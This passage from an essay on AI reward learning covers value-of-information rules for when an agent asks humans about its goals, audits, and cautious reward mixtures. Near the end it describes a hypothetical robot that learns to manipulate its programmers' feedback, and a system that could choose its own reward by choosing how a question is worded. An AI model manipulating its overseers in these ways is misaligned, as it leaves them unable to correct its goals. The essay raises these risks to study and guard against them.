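| q = 0.4 where the rules disagree, 0.2 elsewhere | 139 | 967 | 1,106 |
| q = 0.3 on every case | 35 | 1,326 | 1,361 |
| q = 0.4 on every case | 139 | 5,303 | 5,442 |

The third row assumes that the rules disagree on 8% of cases, so about five of the 59 audit cases are hard. Those five require more than 40% of the audit's answers.

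The factor of 1/v applies only if asking again can produce an answer. When nobody can judge a case, it is better to report it as unresolved than to replace it with an easier one, because replacing such cases would make the audit measure the rule's accuracy on easy cases only.

### When an answer could change the decision

An agent may not need to know which rule is right before it stops asking questions. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (2014) groups hypotheses into decision regions, each containing the hypotheses under which a particular decision would succeed. Testing can stop once all the surviving hypotheses lie in one region.

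In a level where the character can touch the coin and then reach the end, all four rules reward doing both, so the agent can act well without asking any questions. If there is time for only one of the two, the agent needs to ask only whether "coin only" deserves reward. If the person says yes, going for the coin is right under both remaining rules. If the person says no, going to the end is right under "end" and loses nothing under "both", since no available outcome would earn reward. A second question matters only if running to the end has a drawback of its own.

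Armstrong's essay *Reward splintering for AI design* gives a measure with the same property. Let f(r) be the weight of a candidate reward r, which is higher for candidates that are simple and fit the labels. Let m(r) be the most that an agent could expect to earn under r. The measure is

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

If the weights sum to 1, this measure is the expected gain from learning the right reward before acting rather than maximizing the weighted average. When the character can do both, each term is 1 and the measure is 0. If "coin" and "end" are equally likely and the character can do only one, the first term is 1, the second is 0.5, and the measure is 0.5. The essay therefore recommends asking about rewards that fit the labels well but are hard to maximize together.

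A fact can matter a great deal to a person without affecting the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a candy-blending problem in which a planner doesn't know the current price of glucose syrup. The true price lowers the best possible profit but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about it has no value. The paper's benchmark pairs facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that don't. Four language models uncovered 39–52% of the first kind and 32–41% of the second, so their questions were only slightly more focused on facts that change the plan than questions that ignored the decision would be.

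### What an answer is worth

Even if the surviving candidates recommend different actions, asking makes sense only when the expected loss from choosing wrongly exceeds the burden of getting an answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state this as a rule for language-model agents. The value of a question is the expected result after hearing the answer minus the expected result of acting now. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds a fixed penalty per question.

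Suppose the two candidates are "coin" and "end", and the character has time for only one goal. If "coin" is 99% likely to be right and a wrong choice loses 100 points, going for the coin has an expected loss of 1 point, so even a perfectly reliable answer is worth at most 1 point.

If the candidates are equally likely, the expected loss is 50. Suppose each answer costs 1 point and is wrong 20% of the time. The agent can keep asking until one side has a chosen lead:

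| Lead at which to stop | Expected loss from a wrong choice | Cost of answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (don't ask) | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

The best lead is three. If a wrong choice lost 10,000 points, the best lead would be seven and would take about 12 answers on average, so raising the stakes a hundredfold adds only about seven answers.

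The table also shows that a learner that looks only one question ahead can stop too early. After one answer in favour of "coin", the odds are four to one. A second answer can raise them to 16 to one or bring them back to even, but it can't make "end" the better bet. The second answer therefore has no value by itself, so the learner stops after the first, with a total expected cost of 21 instead of 6.4. Dong and colleagues look only one question ahead. So does *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), which compares acting now with asking once and then acting. This shortcut does less harm when a single answer is nearly always right.

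Different questions can depend on each other in the same way. In one of Tang and colleagues' problems, a 25-minute limit on rides doesn't change the best plan for someone who knows only the written records, but it does for someone who also knows the other missing facts.

The decision to ask also depends on the penalty for each question. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that can act on its own diagnosis of a failure or ask a person first. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, its expected loss is 11 − 10p if it acts without asking and 6 − 1.5p if it asks, which includes a penalty of 3 for the question. The robot should therefore ask when p is below 0.59. With a penalty of 1 the threshold rises to 0.82, with a penalty of 6 it falls to 0.24, and with a penalty of 10 the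 robot should never ask.

Rules like these have worked fairly well in tests. Dong and colleagues report that theirs matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, in a guessing game with the highest penalty per question, it scored −0.96 while an agent that never asked scored zero, so it must have asked questions that weren't worth the penalty. On household tasks with users played by a language model, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning agents in the same study asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

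Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let users correct a finished answer. When corrections were easy to make, asking questions beforehand often had no benefit. Relying on corrections suits a draft reply better than a reward, because an agent may train on the wrong reward for a long time before anyone sees a result to correct.

### Who supplies the probabilities and losses?

The value of information gives an AI system a rule for when to ask about its goals, but only once someone has specified the probabilities, the losses and the cost of a question. This addresses one objection to having the system ask, which is that no principled rule exists to keep it from asking so often that it becomes expensive to use, or so rarely that it acts on the wrong goal.

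The losses are the hardest part. If the learner calculates them from the surviving candidates, any harm that all the candidates ignore counts as zero. None of the four rules penalizes harming a monster, so the learner would assign no value to a label on a level where they agree, and it would never request an audit.

The audit therefore has to be justified by something outside the list. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that the chosen rule is wrong on at least 5% of cases, and that using such a rule would be as bad as having to collect 10,000 extra answers. The expected loss is then equivalent to 1,000 answers, so an audit of 590 answers is worth doing. But the 10% and the 10,000 are judgements, and the objection still applies to them.

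### Acting cautiously instead of asking

An agent can also keep several candidates and look for behaviour that does well under all of them, as ACE's prudent agent did with an average of two rewards. Armstrong has suggested a more cautious mixture,

log R₁ + log R₂

Maximizing this is the same as maximizing the product R₁ × R₂. Suppose one outcome scores 9 under the first reward and 1 under the second, while another scores 4 under both. The first has the higher average, 5 to 4, but the second has the higher product, 16 to 9, because multiplying makes it harder for a high score under one reward to make up for a low score under the other.

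The mixture only works if rewards are always positive. With rewards of 0 and 1, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so "coin only" and "end only" score no better than achieving neither. The zero points of the two scales also have to be comparable. Multiplying one reward by ten doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, because it only adds a constant to the logarithm. But adding 100 to the second reward in the example changes the ranking, because the product becomes 909 for the lopsided outcome and 416 for the other.

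Caution can waste a lot. In one of Armstrong's examples, a system has learned from videos of happy people, which fit both "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people". If each reward is proportional to the resources spent on it, the mixture is highest when each gets half, so half of the resources go into videos that nobody wanted. The losses can be even more lopsided when one score is close to zero. The mixture ranks scores of 51 and 0.02 above scores of 100 and 0.01, so maximizing it sacrifices 49 points under one reward to gain a hundredth of a point under the other.

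*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, another of Armstrong's essays, similarly criticizes maximizing the minimum of several rewards, because doing so can sacrifice a potentially unlimited amount of value for a tiny chance of raising the lowest reward. It argues that any good reason for caution can instead go into a weighted average of rewards that includes the known trade-offs. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, which answers earlier claims by Armstrong, disputes that such averaging fully solves the problem. Both titles refer to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines optimize it.

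Neither approach protects against a reward missing from the list. Armstrong's essay quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an optimizer will often give extreme values to variables its objective leaves out. An agent that maximizes a mixture of "coin" and "end" will run through as many monsters as it takes to get both. The guarantee for the minimax-regret training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is also limited, to shifts within the space of levels the designers specified.

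Whether to ask or act cautiously depends on how many points caution loses. In the example with equally likely candidates, asking had a total expected loss of 6.4 points. If a slower route achieves both goals but loses 5 points through delay, the agent should take it without asking. Over ten such levels, though, caution loses 50 points, while asking loses about 9, even with the larger lead that ten levels justify, because the same answers apply to every level.

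### Paying for the count again

Asking the human once is enough only as long as the chosen reward still has a clear meaning. An agent that optimizes a reward produces new cases, and new features in those cases can make the reward ambiguous again. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes a hypothetical AI police officer trained to enforce the law. During training, the law is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the AI. Once the AI is powerful enough to influence the law, "enforce the law" could mean the law as it stood or the law as the AI has changed it. No question during training would have separated these two readings, because the AI's own behaviour created the difference.

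If there are T rounds with K candidates each, and all answers are correct, choosing takes at least T log₂ K labels in the worst case, plus the audits. For ten rounds of four candidates, T log₂ K is 20. With q = 0.2, the number of answers needed grows slightly faster than the number of rounds, because each round adds another chance of failure. Keeping the chance of any wrong choice below 1% over all ten rounds requires a lead of six on each question instead of four, so choosing takes 200 answers. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% requires a lead of seven in the audits, which takes about 6,880 answers. The total is about 7,080, compared with 6,030 for ten separate budgets of 603.

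The number of splits doesn't have to keep growing because, according to the essay, a later feature can reunite two rewards. For example, an AI that has learned to make people happy and to enforce the law might discover that its programmers approve of both, and it could then use their approval to settle cases where the two conflict.

Repeated questioning may also stop working. *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* describes a surgical robot that gets reward for destroying blue objects, which turn out to be mostly dyed cancer cells. The robot becomes cautious, asks its programmers what they meant, and repeats this as its abilities grow. It then notices biases in their answers and eventually learns to predict and manipulate them. After that, their feedback contains no information for it, and it has to remain somewhat cautious permanently. This is a sketch of a possible design, and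 nobody has shown that a system would go through these stages.

If one wording of a question would get a yes and another a no, a system that knows which is which could choose its own reward by choosing the wording. A predictable answer isn't a problem if the system can predict it because it already understands what people want. The splintering essay suggests training the system on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but notes that a sufficiently capable system could get around this. Having people write the questions, or asking in several wordings, would at least make this kind of manipulation easier to notice.

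### Signs that the list needs reopening

Contradictory answers to a question are the earliest sign that an assumption is wrong. With q = 0.2 and a lead of four, fewer than 1% of questions should need more than 18 answers. If a question needs more, the error rate may be higher than assumed, or the cases may differ in a feature missing from the list. Comparing the yes cases with the no cases may reveal the feature. For example, most of the no cases might include a harmed monster.

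If people often abstain on one kind of case, the question may depend on something they can't see or haven't decided. When judges hold stable but conflicting views, the list may need two candidates where it had one.

A failed audit is the strongest sign that the chosen rule is wrong. With a lead of six, a perfect rule fails the audit only 1.4% of the time, so even one settled verdict against the chosen rule deserves an explanation. A bad rule usually fails early. In the monster example, the first error in "coin" appears after about 105 answers on average.

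It may take more than one question to learn from the person what went wrong. When Tang and colleagues had 19 people respond to planning agents, 43% of the replies after an incorrect plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. A simulated user left it out 7% of the time, so a budget based on simulated answers would include too few questions for this step. Once somebody has named the missing feature and added it to the list, the next audit needs new random cases, because the old ones were used to choose the new candidates.
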